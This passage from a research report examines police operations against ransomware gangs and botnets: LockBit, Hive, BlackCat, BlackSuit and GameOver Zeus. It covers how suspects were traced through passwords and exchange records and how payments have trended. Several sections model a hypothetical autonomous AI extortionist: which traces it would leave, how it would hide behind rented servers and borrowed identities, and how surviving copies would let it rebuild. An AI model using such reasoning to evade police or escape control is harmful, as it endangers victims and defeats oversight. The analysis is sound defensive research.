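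However, LockBitSupp's reputation was suffering before the police acted. Two leading criminal forums, XSS and Exploit, had already banned him, which Trend Micro noted left him with fewer places to reassure his affiliates. After the takeover, one access broker advertised stolen logins but refused to sell to anyone from LockBit. The broker may have feared the police, or may have been put off by another criminal's public complaint that LockBitSupp had not paid him properly.

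The drop in payments has a legal explanation as well. American companies may not pay people on the Treasury's sanctions list. After May 2024 that list included the man who took a fifth of LockBit's ransoms, so a company might refuse to pay even if it believed LockBit's promises.

BlackCat offers a rough comparison. The FBI seized its websites and helped victims recover their files, but ran no messaging campaign on this scale. Intel 471 counted 89 BlackCat victims in the 75 days before that operation and 63 in the 75 days after, a fall of 29%, which is smaller than LockBit's. The messages may explain some of the difference, but the baselines differ and the police also hit LockBit harder in other ways.

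Other research suggests that seizing servers can be enough to stop a group. *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, studied 17 groups that had active leak sites when the authorities or security companies acted against them. Seven stopped, eight continued and two changed their names. The groups that stopped had most often lost a leak-site server. The data ended two weeks after Operation Cronos began, so it provides little evidence about LockBit itself. One police officer interviewed for the study pointed out that losing a leak site also damages a gang's reputation, which makes it hard to find a purely technical takedown for comparison.

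Foster credits a combination of technical action, arrests, sanctions and clear publicity, delivered in sequence, and the NCA does not claim that psychology alone produced the result. RUSI's *Measuring Offensive Cyber Effects with Brand Monitoring* (2026) proposes tracking what criminals and victims say about a gang after an operation, but acknowledges that police can't damage a brand without technical action. Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, warn against confusing publicity with impact.

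The break-in probably caused much of the loss of trust, and the messages publicized it. Because of the break-in, the police were not bluffing when they claimed to know the affiliates' names. The messages kept LockBitSupp from passing the takeover off as an outage or a defaced website, and Trend Micro thought that the screenshots of the control panel ended any doubt that it was more than that. An affiliate who saw them could have left without being frightened or angry, simply because he noticed that the police had read his chats and that LockBitSupp, who had run the compromised system, was also building its replacement.

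Other criminals seem to have drawn the same conclusion. Rival gangs tried to find out how the police had got in, and an operator of the Snatch ransomware warned that they were all at risk. Forum users searched old posts for clues. This may have made it harder for gangs the police had not acted against to operate, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Operation Endgame

Police used similar methods in Operation Endgame, a series of actions against the malware that ransomware gangs use to get into networks. Europol first announced the operation in May 2024. The operation has its own website, with countdown clocks and short animated videos that taunt suspects and invite people with information to get in touch.

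Many of Operation Endgame's messages concern people who rent or sell criminal tools. As with LockBit, the police want customers to doubt that a supplier can protect them. Researchers have less evidence about the effect than they do for LockBit, partly because Endgame has targeted many services at once, leaving no single brand to follow.

### An attacker with no partners and no fear of arrest

If LockBit had been one AI system working alone, with no reputation among other criminals and no fear of arrest, most of the Cronos messages would have had no audience. There would have been no affiliates to see the warning when they logged in, or to leave over the rumour that the administrator was an informant. The system would not have needed recruits, so figures on how little they earned would not have mattered.

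Naming LockBit's administrator would also have achieved little if the administrator had been an AI. If naming Khoroshev worked, it was because he wanted to stay anonymous and had assets and travel plans to lose. An AI system might still change its behaviour if it learned that police had identified it, for instance by moving to other machines. But it would do so to avoid losing its resources, so the threat would come from the seizure rather than the announcement.

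Distrust could affect an AI that dealt with other criminals. A broker who believed the police were watching an AI buyer might refuse to sell it stolen passwords, as one broker refused LockBit. The AI could offer to pay in advance, which would protect the seller from being cheated but not from being traced.

The police message to victims would remain most effective against an AI extortionist. Neither a person nor a piece of software can prove that it has deleted every copy of a file, so a company that knows LockBit kept data after payment has reason to doubt any extortionist who promises to delete it. LockBit was well known and had a record that police could discredit. An unknown AI would have no record to discredit, but it would also have to win each victim's trust without one.

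The decryption keys would also work, as would the FBI's unlocking tool, but the police would first have to find and break into the system where the AI kept the keys.

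## Were ransomware criminals identified through carelessness or through contact they could not avoid?

Police could threaten LockBit's administrator only because they had worked out who he was. One common explanation of how investigators identify offenders is that they give themselves away through lapses, such as reusing an old username, boasting or taking a holiday in a country that will extradite them. Another is that anyone who rents servers, talks to victims and moves money leaves records on other people's systems. If lapses explain most identifications, an AI that never got tired or showed off would be much harder to find than a person, but if unavoidable contact explains them, it would be nearly as easy to find.

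Public cases involve both carelessness and unavoidable contact, often in the same investigation. In these cases, the clue that identifies a suspect often differs from the mistake that lets police arrest him.

### Matveev's old passwords

Mikhail Matveev is probably the most boastful ransomware criminal on record. As "Wazawaka", he sold access to companies' networks and claimed that LockBit had paid him about $500,000 in the six months to September 2020. The journalist Brian Krebs named him in January 2022 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2022), using records mostly more than ten years old.

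Data from the security firm Constella Intelligence showed that Wazawaka's accounts always used one of three unusual passwords. One email address linked to those passwords had been used to register a profile on VKontakte, a Russian social network, in the name of Mikhail "Mix" Matveev. It had also been used to register a website whose listed owner in 2009 was a Mikhail P. Matveyev in Abakan, Siberia. Wazawaka had also given out an instant-messaging number on a crime forum, and Krebs found the same number on a discussion site for a town of about 4,400 people in that region.

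Matveev's vanity confirmed Krebs's identification of him but did not lead to it, because the boasting came later. About a month after Krebs's article, a man who looked like Matveev posted videos of himself on Twitter in which he congratulated Krebs on his work and said "I just love myself a lot", according to Krebs (2023). That August, Matveev confirmed several of his aliases in an interview with The Record. The US Treasury mentioned his media interviews when it sanctioned him in 2023. Prosecutors charged him the same year and may have used other evidence.

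Krebs suggested that Wazawaka was careless because he felt safe. He still used his old VKontakte password on the XSS forum, where his account's only other protection was a one-time code. In 2021 he had advised other criminals never to go abroad and assured them that "Mother Russia will help you".

That protection has limits. In late 2024, Russian authorities reportedly arrested Matveev for writing a program that encrypts companies' data (SecurityWeek). They had also detained 14 suspected members of the REvil group in the weeks before the invasion of Ukraine (KrebsOnSecurity, 2024).

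### Exchange accounts in real names

The case against Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian living in Moscow, depended much more on money. US prosecutors accused him of extorting victims for Karakurt, a group linked to Conti that stole data and threatened to publish it. In an affidavit, the FBI agent Connor Lentz (2023), in *Criminal Complaint*, described how investigators followed a ransom of 5.18 bitcoin, about $250,000, that an Ohio company paid in September 2021:

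1. About a tenth of the ransom, 0.52 bitcoin, passed through a series of transactions into a tumbler, a service that mixes many customers' coins to hide where they came from.
2. A tracing firm working for the FBI matched that money to seven smaller deposits that left the tumbler for a group of addresses nobody had used before.
3. On 29 September the same addresses received 1.39 bitcoin from an account at a US cryptocurrency firm. In the same block of Bitcoin transactions, the combined 1.91 bitcoin moved on to Garantex, a Russian exchange that the US later sanctioned.
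4. Lentz took the timing to mean that one person probably controlled both the addresses and the US account. The US firm's records gave the account holder's name as Zolotarjovs, along with his phone number, email address, driving licence and passport.

Combining the two sums was a lapse, since he could have kept the ransom money away from an account in his own name. A second trail followed part of another suspected Karakurt ransom, from January 2022, to a service inside Garantex that changed bitcoin into rubles. The US Secret Service had obtained Garantex's data with a search warrant, and the account there used the same email address. He could have chosen a different address, but he needed to use some exchange to get rubles.

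The rest of the evidence connected Zolotarjovs to the crimes. An informant gave the FBI a login for Karakurt's private chat server, and the FBI later copied about 18,500 messages from it under search warrants. One user, "Sforza_cesarini", called an attack on a Missouri company "my handiwork". Connections to Sforza's instant-messaging account and Zolotarjovs's email came from the same internet addresses at about the same times.

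In autumn 2023 a person posing as an independent researcher offered to sell the FBI information about Karakurt for about $365,000 in bitcoin. He sent a screenshot of the chat server that showed his avatar, a white "S" in a brown box, which only the user Sforza had. By then the FBI already had Zolotarjovs's name. Police in Georgia arrested him that December, according to The Record's *US charges alleged member of Russian Karakurt ransomware group*.

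Aleksey Volkov, a Russian, broke into companies' networks and passed the access to the Yanluowang ransomware gang. According to The Record's *Russian hacker to plead guilty to aiding Yanluowang ransomware group* (2025), the FBI obtained a server containing chats in which "chubaka.kor" offered a gang member access to victims. Agents then traced ransom payments to an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, which confirmed that the customer had verified the account with a Russian passport in Volkov's name.

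Two victims had paid about $1.5 million, and Volkov's share was more than $256,000. Italian police arrested him in Rome in 2023, and he later pleaded guilty. Using his own passport was careless, but the chats and payments are harder to call careless, because an access broker has to talk to his customers and receive his share somehow.

### A salary and a holiday

Court papers give less detail about what first led police to LockBit's developers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Dual Russian And Israeli National As Developer Of Lockbit Ransomware* describes the allegations against Rostislav Panev, whom Israeli authorities arrested in August 2024. Between June 2022 and February 2024, LockBit's administrator allegedly sent him about $10,000 a month through mixing services, more than $230,000 in total. His computer held login details for LockBit's control panel and for a hidden store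 of its source code. Prosecutors say he admitted to working for the group.

The computer's contents show what Panev did, but police found them only after arresting him. US authorities already had significant independent evidence when police took over LockBit's servers that February, according to The Record's *US unseals complaint against Russian-Israeli accused of working for LockBit*. The payments may have been part of that evidence. Mixing services hide the origin of a single transfer better than that of similar sums arriving every month.

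According to Sophos, police announced in October 2024 that they had arrested a LockBit developer at France's request while he was on holiday outside Russia. TechSpot reported that he had travelled in August to a territory with an extradition agreement with France, and that the authorities had not revealed his name or the country. He could be Panev, since the month matches, but Panev is an Israeli citizen whose arrest was requested by US authorities.

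Either way, police don't ask another country to arrest a tourist unless they already know who he is. The holiday let them reach him, but the clue that identified him isn't public. Police also arrested Volkov and Zolotarjovs outside Russia, and records from cryptocurrency exchanges identified both men.

### A careful suspect orders food

Thalha Jubair's case is a better test of whether careful habits are enough to avoid being identified. He is a British teenager whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 over attacks by Scattered Spider, a loose network of hackers. The US Department of Justice said he "went to great and sophisticated lengths to keep himself anonymous".

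Prosecutors say they traced cryptocurrency from a wallet on a server he controlled to gift card purchases. The cards paid for a food delivery to his apartment complex on 13 May 2024, according to The Record, and other cards paid for gaming accounts linked to an account registered to him. A witness also connected him to a Telegram account and picked out his photograph.

If the allegations are true, a careful offender still exposed himself because he wanted to use the money. That favours the explanation that contact was unavoidable, since ransom money is worth little to a person who can't spend it. But an analyst quoted by CyberScoop said that officials had known who Jubair was a year earlier and needed a way to make a case. They may therefore have used the food delivery to prove his identity rather than to discover it.

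### How common is each kind of mistake?

Erik van de Sandt, an academic and police officer, used confidential police sources on some of the most serious offenders to study how cybercriminals protect themselves. His thesis, *The technical computer security practices of cyber criminals* (2019), explains their choices partly through economics. He found that criminals have countermeasures for every stage of a crime, from preparation to aftermath, and that these are now so widely available that they are a main cause of the police's difficulties. But he also found that every method of committing cybercrime has weaknesses, some of them unavoidable.

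His conclusion partly supports both explanations, but it covers only which kinds of weakness exist, not how often each leads to an identification. Other observations are less systematic. KrebsOnSecurity wrote in 2024 that most accomplished cybercriminals try hard to separate their real names from their usernames, while some long-established Russian hackers hardly bother. In an older case, Andrey Ghinkul, an operator of the Dridex botnet, had linked his nickname "Smilex" to his real name, according to research described by BetaNews. Apparently no one has published a count of how often each kind of mistake occurs across a large group of offenders.

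Counting known cases can't show whether carelessness led to identification, because those cases include only offenders whom investigators identified. Suppose that 80% of them had reused a password. To learn whether reuse led to their identification, a researcher would also need to know how common it was among unidentified offenders. If *a* is the share of identified offenders who reused a password and *b* is the share of unidentified offenders who did, the odds ratio is [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)]. If *a* and *b* are both 80%, the ratio is 1, and reuse doesn't help predict who gets caught. If *b* is 30%, the ratio is about 9, and reuse is strongly associated with getting caught. Court papers can provide a rough estimate of *a* but not of *b*.

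Leaked databases could help a little. LockBit's leaked panel contained the passwords of many people whom police have presumably never identified. Researchers could check how many of those passwords also appear in leaks from ordinary websites. But most of the panel's users were newcomers, so researchers would learn little about experienced criminals.

LockBit also shows how few ransomware criminals are publicly identified. By December 2024, prosecutors in New Jersey had charged seven members. Five were affiliates, fewer than 3% of the 194 that police had counted, although other countries had made a few more arrests. The rest were not necessarily careful, since many had never earned a ransom and police may have had little interest in them.

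The four defendants still at large, including Matveev, were all Russian nationals. Police knew their names, so better security would not explain why they were free. Russia rarely hands over its citizens, so the Russians who end up in American courts are mostly those who left the country. Their cases therefore exaggerate how much the mistake of traveling helps police identify people.

The type of clue found also depends on who is investigating. Krebs could search leaked forum data and old website registrations, so he found reused passwords and contact details. The FBI could demand customer records from exchanges, so its court papers describe many payments. Carelessness would therefore look more common in a collection of news stories than in a collection of indictments, where financial records would look decisive.

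Even the indictments are incomplete. Lentz wrote that his affidavit left out some of what he knew, because an affidavit only needs enough evidence to justify an arrest. Police also have good reasons not to reveal informants or methods they want to use again.

### Which clues would an AI leave?

These cases can show which clues depend on the offender being human, but not how common each mistake is. The table compares the main public clue in each case with what an autonomous AI extortionist would probably leave in the same position.

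| Suspect | Main public clue | What an AI might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Matveev | Passwords and contact details he had used since about 2009 | Little, because it would have no earlier life under a real name |
| Zolotarjovs | Ransom money combined with money from an account in his name | The same transactions, ending at an account that might belong to someone else |
| Volkov | A share of ransoms paid into an account verified with his passport | The payment and the account, but no passport of its own |
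| Panev | Monthly pay, and login details on his computer | Login details on any machine that police seized, but no pay if it worked alone |
| LockBit developer arrested on holiday | Not public | No travel, but machines that must be in some country |
| Jubair | Gift cards bought from a wallet on a server | The wallet and the server, but no food delivery |

Without their vanity, these criminals would have been only slightly harder to identify. Matveev's videos and Sforza's remark about his handiwork helped investigators confirm their findings, but neither first revealed a name. Fatigue and habit matter more, because people reuse passwords and addresses that are easy to remember. A program can easily create and store a new password for every account.

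Russia's protection seems to have made Matveev careless, and because it ended at the border, leaving the country was dangerous for anyone the police had identified. An AI would have no reason to travel, but it would also have no state to shelter it unless its machines were in a country that ignored foreign requests.

Of the differences between an AI extortionist and a human one, the lack of a body would matter most to investigators. In these cases, they followed money or messages until they reached something that belonged to one person, such as a passport or a home address. With an AI, the same trail might end at a rented server or an account opened with a stolen or borrowed identity. The AI would presumably spend its money on computing rather than on personal purchases such as takeaway food, but its suppliers would also keep records.

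Clues from the attack itself would also remain. An extortionist has to contact the victim, supply a payment address and put any stolen data somewhere. In the Karakurt case, a Texas company found the login for the attackers' file server in a configuration file on one of its infected machines. Its representatives logged in without telling the FBI beforehand and saw the company's files alongside folders that seemed to belong to other victims.

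### Software can repeat a mistake everywhere

Software can make the mistake of leaving a server's login on a victim's machine as easily as a person can. An attack tool with this flaw may repeat it in every attack, and any victim who finds the login could expose all the other attacks.

Suppose a human attacker has a 5% chance of leaving a revealing trace in each attack, independently of the others. Over 50 attacks, the chance of at least one trace is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and he would leave two or three on average. Now suppose an AI uses identical methods every time, with a 5% chance that those methods contain a flaw that leaves a trace. There is a 95% chance that the AI leaves no such trace, but if the flaw exists, it is present in all 50 attacks.

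In this example, consistency makes the AI much less likely to slip but any slip far more damaging, because investigators can connect every attack to the same source. Real systems would fall somewhere between the two, since language models don't do exactly the same thing each time. AI-run operations have also made avoidable mistakes. The Aur0ra group left its files exposed, and JADEPUFFER's code contained descriptions of its own steps.

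Attackers can also be recognised by their methods without making a mistake. Karakurt's members began using the names TommyLeaks and Schoolboys Ransomware Gang because US sanctions on Conti were discouraging victims from paying. Lentz thought an attack by TommyLeaks closely matched Karakurt's methods, and the members complained in their chats that people had already connected the new names to the old ones. An AI that worked the same way each time would have a similar problem, and many copies of it would spread the pattern faster than one gang could.

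An AI could correct a flaw across all its copies at once, whereas Matveev kept the same password for a decade. But the AI would first have to learn that the flaw was exposing it. Karakurt's members found out because the connection had become public, and police who are using a clue have good reason to keep it secret.

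## How quickly do ransomware groups recover when their servers are seized?

Police often can't arrest the person who runs a ransomware group, even when they know who it is, so they target the group's servers instead. Several groups were attacking again within days or weeks of a seizure. Their income recovered more slowly, if at all, but other groups soon brought the total number of attacks back up. Police achieved the most when they took something the group could not replace, as they did with Hive.

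### How the FBI used Hive's own keys

Hive had attacked more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Department of Justice Disrupts Hive Ransomware Variant* (2023). The FBI's operation against it had four steps:

1. In late July 2022 agents got into Hive's computer network and captured the keys that unlock victims' files.
2. For the next six months they passed keys to organisations that Hive was extorting. The Justice Department gave three examples: a Texas school district that faced a $5 million ransom, a Louisiana hospital that faced $3 million and a food services company that faced $10 million.
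3. They also helped earlier victims. Industrial Cyber's *DOJ ‘disrupts’ Hive ransomware group* puts the total at more than 300 keys for victims under attack and more than 1,000 for previous ones.
4. In January 2023, with German and Dutch police, they seized the servers and websites that Hive used to communicate with its members.

Engadget reported at the time that the Justice Department had announced no arrests. The operation depended on Hive keeping its keys on a computer that investigators could enter and on nobody at Hive noticing the intrusion, not on members boasting, quarreling or traveling. Both conditions could also hold for an AI extortionist, though one that checked its own systems constantly might spot an intruder sooner.

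The FBI had to keep its access secret while Hive went on attacking people. Seizing the servers in July would have interrupted the attacks at once, but the FBI could then have helped only the victims whose keys it already had.

The Justice Department says the keys spared victims from paying $130 million. That figure is the total Hive demanded, but some victims would have refused to pay and others would have bargained, so the real saving was probably smaller.

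### BlackCat, BlackSuit and KillSec

BlackCat recovered quickly from the FBI's action in December 2023. Intel 471 counted 63 victims that the group claimed in the next 75 days, and BlackCat received the Change Healthcare ransom 73 days after the Justice Department announced the operation. Its operators still had their software and could offer affiliates a larger share of ransoms to stay. The group closed in March 2024 because it chose to steal from one of those affiliates.

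On 24 July 2025 the authorities took down four servers and nine web domains used by the ransomware group BlackSuit, according to the Justice Department. SC Media reported that these included the sites where the group published stolen data and negotiated with victims.

The IRS's *Justice Department announces coordinated actions to disrupt the operations of BlackSuit* (2025) reports that the US also seized cryptocurrency worth $1,091,453. The money came from a ransom of about $1.4 million that a victim paid in April 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Authorities Seize $1m from BlackSuit Ransomware Group*, someone repeatedly moved it in and out of an account at a cryptocurrency exchange until the exchange froze it in January 2024. That was 18 months before police took the servers.

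BlackSuit was itself a new name for an older group. ICE (2025), the US immigration and customs agency that led the operation, described it as the successor to Royal. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious transactions from financial institutions, lists the two names separately in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025). It linked about $70 million in payments to Royal and $73 million to BlackSuit.

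Together that is $143 million, which would put the group third on FinCEN's list, behind BlackCat ($395 million) and LockBit ($252 million). The group seems to have lost little by changing its name. The money seized in 2025 was less than 1% of the $143 million, though FinCEN's figures include some attempted payments and stop at the end of 2024.

In 2026 Spanish and German authorities, working with Europol, dismantled a smaller group called KillSec and arrested three people. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that one of them was a 16-year-old suspected operator in Alicante, Spain.

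| Group | What police took | What happened next | What the group kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive, January 2023 | Decryption keys, servers and websites | Date of any return unclear | Its members, since police announced no arrests |
| BlackCat, December 2023 | Several websites | 63 victims in 75 days, and a $22 million ransom on day 73 | Operators, software and enough affiliates to continue |
| BlackSuit, July 2025 | Four servers, nine domains and about $1.1 million | Date of any return unclear | Nearly all of its reported ransom income, unless it had spent it |
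| KillSec, 2026 | The operation itself, with three arrests | Too recent to judge | Unclear |

LockBit kept its name and had a new leak site within five days of the seizure. Any recovery by Hive or BlackSuit is harder to date because people who join another gang or choose a new name have no reason to announce it.

### What happened when police seized DDoS-for-hire sites

Researchers have measured a takedown much more precisely in another criminal market, that of "booters", websites that sell DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which had lost domains in December. The NCA also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

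Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied both waves in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Police redirected the seized domains to a page hosted by the researchers, who could log every visit. The researchers also had about 47 million records of DDoS attacks from July 2021 to June 2023, drawn from two honeypot networks and NETSCOUT's customers. As a further check, they collected the attack counts that 207 booters published about themselves.

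The researchers fitted a statistical model to weekly attack counts, allowing for the long-term trend and the time of year, to estimate how far each wave of seizures moved the count from its expected level. A coefficient *b* in this model multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^*b*. For the first wave, the estimate from one honeypot network was *b* = −0.499, meaning attacks were 39% lower than expected (e^−0.499 ≈ 0.61).

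The same calculation gives a fall of 43% for the other honeypot network and 13% for the booters' own figures. In the NETSCOUT data, it gives a fall of 16% for UDP attacks, the type most closely associated with booters. All four falls are statistically significant, and the researchers summarise the effect as 20–40%. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 39% figure runs from about 3% to 62%.

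Attacks returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. The second wave of takedowns had no significant effect in any of the data. Christmas may explain part of the first fall, since DDoS attacks often decline then. Two of the four sources also showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so the researchers treat their estimate as an upper limit.

The websites came back much faster than that. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters reopened, half of them within 19 hours. After the second wave, all 11 reopened, with a median of 42 hours. The median time from registering a new domain to having a working site fell from eight hours to two.

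The reopened sites, though, attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the seized sites had. Attacks recovered because customers could switch to other sites. Two booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves, and small new sites appeared.

The same pattern seems to hold for ransomware. LockBit was back online within days but didn't regain its business, while other gangs kept the total number of attacks high. The six-week figure for booters probably doesn't apply to ransomware, because police mainly seized the booters' domains, which are cheap to replace. A ransomware group's servers may hold decryption keys, stolen data and its negotiations with victims, so losing them should disrupt the group for longer.

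On the other hand, many booter customers are thought to be teenagers, who may lose interest. A ransomware affiliate can earn hundreds of thousands of dollars from one victim, so they have a much stronger reason to find a new supplier. Ransomware attacks are also harder to count, because researchers rely heavily on leak sites, where gangs exaggerate their victim lists.

### Have takedowns reduced ransom payments?

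Chainalysis estimates total ransom payments by tracing cryptocurrency. The table takes its totals for 2021 to 2023 from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*, and those for 2024 and 2025 from Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). The share of victims who paid is also Chainalysis's estimate, as given in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

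| Year | Total payments | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | – |
| 2022 | $567 million | 78.9% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 72.2% |
| 2024 | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million | 28% |

The 2025 total is likely to rise. Chainalysis first put 2024 at $813 million and later added about 10% as it identified more payments. It had raised its 2022 figure by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. A 10% increase would bring 2025 to about $900 million, slightly more than the revised 2024 total, so payments were probably flat between the two years.

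The share of victims who paid fell from 63.8% to 28% in one year, while gangs claimed 50% more victims in 2025. If both changes are accurate, there were about a third fewer payments (1.5 × 28 ÷ 63.8 ≈ 0.66), and the average payment was about 40% larger. But Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied them from other gangs, which would make the share who paid look lower than it was.

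Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, publishes quarterly payment rates from its own cases. In the third quarter of 2025, 23% of victims paid, and the rate was 19% in cases where the attackers only stole data, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. By the second quarter of 2026, the overall rate had reached a new low and the rate for theft alone was 15%, Coveware reported in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

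The amounts Coveware's clients pay vary widely from quarter to quarter. In that quarter the average payment nearly tripled to $1.88 million, largely because a few law firms paid the Silent Ransom Group, while the median halved to $150,000. In the next quarter the average fell to just over $1 million and the median rose to $400,000.

According to FinCEN, reported payments fell from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, after the actions against BlackCat and LockBit. Incidents fell by only 2%, from 1,512 to 1,476. The average payment per incident dropped from about $730,000 to $500,000, while the median payment fell by just 11%. This suggests that the largest ransoms became rarer, as one would expect after police disrupted the two gangs that earned the most.

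Payments can also fall this much without a comparable takedown. Chainalysis's total dropped by $416 million in 2022. The FBI's Hive keys could explain at most $130 million of that drop, and only if every victim would have paid in full. The total then nearly doubled the next year. Chainalysis lists other reasons for the weak payments of 2025, including better incident response and closer attention from regulators.

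Takedowns have not reduced the number of claimed attacks for long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) describes research in which Nord Security credits police action with reducing activity in 2025. But Chainalysis, using data from the tracking site eCrime.ch, calls 2025 the most active year on record. Check Point counted 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier quarter.

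Sophos's surveys offer only mixed support for better backups as an explanation. About two-thirds of large companies whose data was encrypted used backups to help restore it, yet just over half paid the ransom, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026). Across companies of all sizes, Sophos (2026) found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid, about the same as the average of the past four years.

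The decline in the share of victims who pay is clearest among those who lost only a copy of their data and would be paying to keep it private. A shift towards attacks that steal data without encrypting it could lower the overall rate even if victims were as willing to pay as before. Suppose half of encrypted victims pay and 15% of the others do. If encryption attacks fall from 80% of cases to 40%, the overall rate falls from 43% to 29%.

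Attitudes seem to have changed as well. The Cl0p group specialises in stealing data from many companies through one flaw in shared software. Coveware estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that nearly 25% of victims paid in Cl0p's first such campaign, in 2021, and argues that the method has since become much less effective.

Coveware thinks victims have learned that paying doesn't guarantee their stolen data will be deleted. It cites the software company Klue, which attackers hit in June 2026. A ransom was reportedly paid, but a second criminal group turned out to have kept samples of the data. Coveware also cites LockBit, whose servers still held data from victims who had paid. Police discovered that only by seizing the servers, so the takedown probably also contributed to later refusals to pay.

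Corsin Camichel, the founder of eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that gangs are turning to small and medium-sized companies because they expect them to pay faster. Smaller targets should mean smaller payments, but Chainalysis's median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Small companies may be refusing to pay, which would leave mostly larger payments in the data. Coveware's cases don't show a shift to smaller victims either, as its median victim size rose by 50% in the second quarter of 2026, to 750 employees.

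Refusal to pay for silence is the best supported of these explanations, and takedowns probably explain part of the fall in 2024. A single seizure now affects less of the market. LockBit accounted for a quarter of named victims in 2023, while the two largest groups in the third quarter of 2026, Qilin and The Gentlemen, together accounted for that share. Check Point counted 117 active groups that quarter, and the top ten had 49% of the victims, down from 71% at the start of the year.

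### What the groups kept

Groups rebuilt because police usually left them most of what they needed, most importantly skilled people who were still free. According to the Nord Security researchers, the founder of The Gentlemen appears to have led one of Qilin's best affiliate crews until he fell out with the group over an unpaid share. He then offered former colleagues 90% of each ransom, and without needing Qilin's servers, his group slightly outpaced Qilin in the firm's count for the third quarter of 2026.

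Code is easy to keep because anyone can copy it. After the first wave of booter seizures, one operator offered his site's source code for sale. Groups need money for new servers and break-ins, but break-ins have become cheaper. Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026.

Affiliates have been the hardest to win back. LockBit posted fewer victims each quarter in 2026 and dropped out of the ten largest groups. Researchers suggest that affiliates who had left for rival gangs had settled there and saw no reason to return.

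An AI's skill and code would both consist largely of the model's files and the software that lets it act. A single surviving copy would preserve both, but it would need to be started on a powerful enough machine. The hardest thing to replace would therefore be computing power rather than affiliates, and money would matter mainly for renting it. An AI that used a company's model through an account would not have the model's files, so it could lose its skill when the company closed the account. An AI might also be less likely to give up. After the first wave of seizures, 23 of the 48 booters never came back, and messages from some operators suggest they had decided the business was too risky. An AI would stop for that reason only if it gave similar weight to the risk of being shut down.

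## What do botnet takedowns show about seizing computers spread across the world?

Police could seize the servers of Hive and LockBit because there were fairly few. A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. It may include hundreds of thousands of machines in homes and offices around the world, too many for anyone to collect. In the biggest cases, police instead took over the channel that carried the criminals' instructions, and twice they used it to disable the malware.

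Ransomware gangs have used botnets to get into victims' networks. An AI extortionist might also want one to hide behind or to run on.

### How infected computers receive instructions

In the simplest botnet design, every infected machine contacts a command-and-control server. *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson* (Peterson, 2014), an FBI agent's statement to a US court, explains that this design is easy to run but easy to disrupt, because cutting the link to the server frees every machine.

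One way to cut the link is sinkholing, which redirects the machines' traffic to a server that defenders control. Malware usually finds its server by looking up a domain name. The registry, the organisation that manages all names with a given ending such as .com, can change where that name leads. The defenders can then count the machines that connect and warn their owners.

Criminals responded with domain generation algorithms, which produce a long, regularly changing list of domain names. Every infected machine produces the same list, so the criminals need to register only one name to regain contact. Defenders who work out the algorithm can predict future lists, but they have to deal with every name on them.

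The GameOver Zeus botnet used 1,000 domain names a week as a backup way for infected machines to reach the criminals. Each machine started at a random point on the list and tried one name after another until it got an answer. Suppose 250,000 machines are searching, the criminals have registered one name, and any answer ends the search. If defenders have only blocked the other 999 names, all 250,000 machines eventually reach the criminals, because no other name answers. If defenders have redirected those names to a sinkhole, a server of their own that answers, the only machines that reach the criminals are those that start at their name, about one in 1,000, or 250 that week. Redirecting names therefore works much better than blocking them, but even one missed name gives the criminals some machines back.

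A sinkhole can be very small. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* describes how, in July 2014, the firm took over a single domain name generated by a later version of Gameover Zeus. In the next 12 hours, 177 infected machines contacted it, including 32 in the US and 32 in India. Only the malware's operators could read its encrypted messages, so the firm could count and locate the machines but probably couldn't control them.

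In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of others, called peers, and exchanges instructions with them, so the network doesn't need a central server. To sinkhole it, defenders have to change the lists until the machines communicate only with computers the defenders control.

### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords and installed CryptoLocker, an early ransomware program. It combined a peer-to-peer network with generated domain names but still depended on some central machines. According to Peterson, several thousand infected computers relayed orders and stolen data, and the data ended up on "master drop" servers that the operators used.

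On 28 May 2014 a federal court in Pittsburgh granted a temporary restraining order under laws that allow the US government to seek injunctions against fraud and illegal interception. The government applied in secret because the operators could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours. They had already done so many times in response to researchers' work, including attempts at sinkholing. The operation began two days later and had three main parts:

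1. Security companies spread a controlled list of peers through the network, which cut infected machines off from the operators, according to CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014).
2. Registries in the US redirected the generated names to substitute servers. The Russian registry blocked names ending in .ru, and the court ordered 20 American internet providers to block generated names as well, according to Addis and Garrick (2014), in *Botnet Takedowns*.
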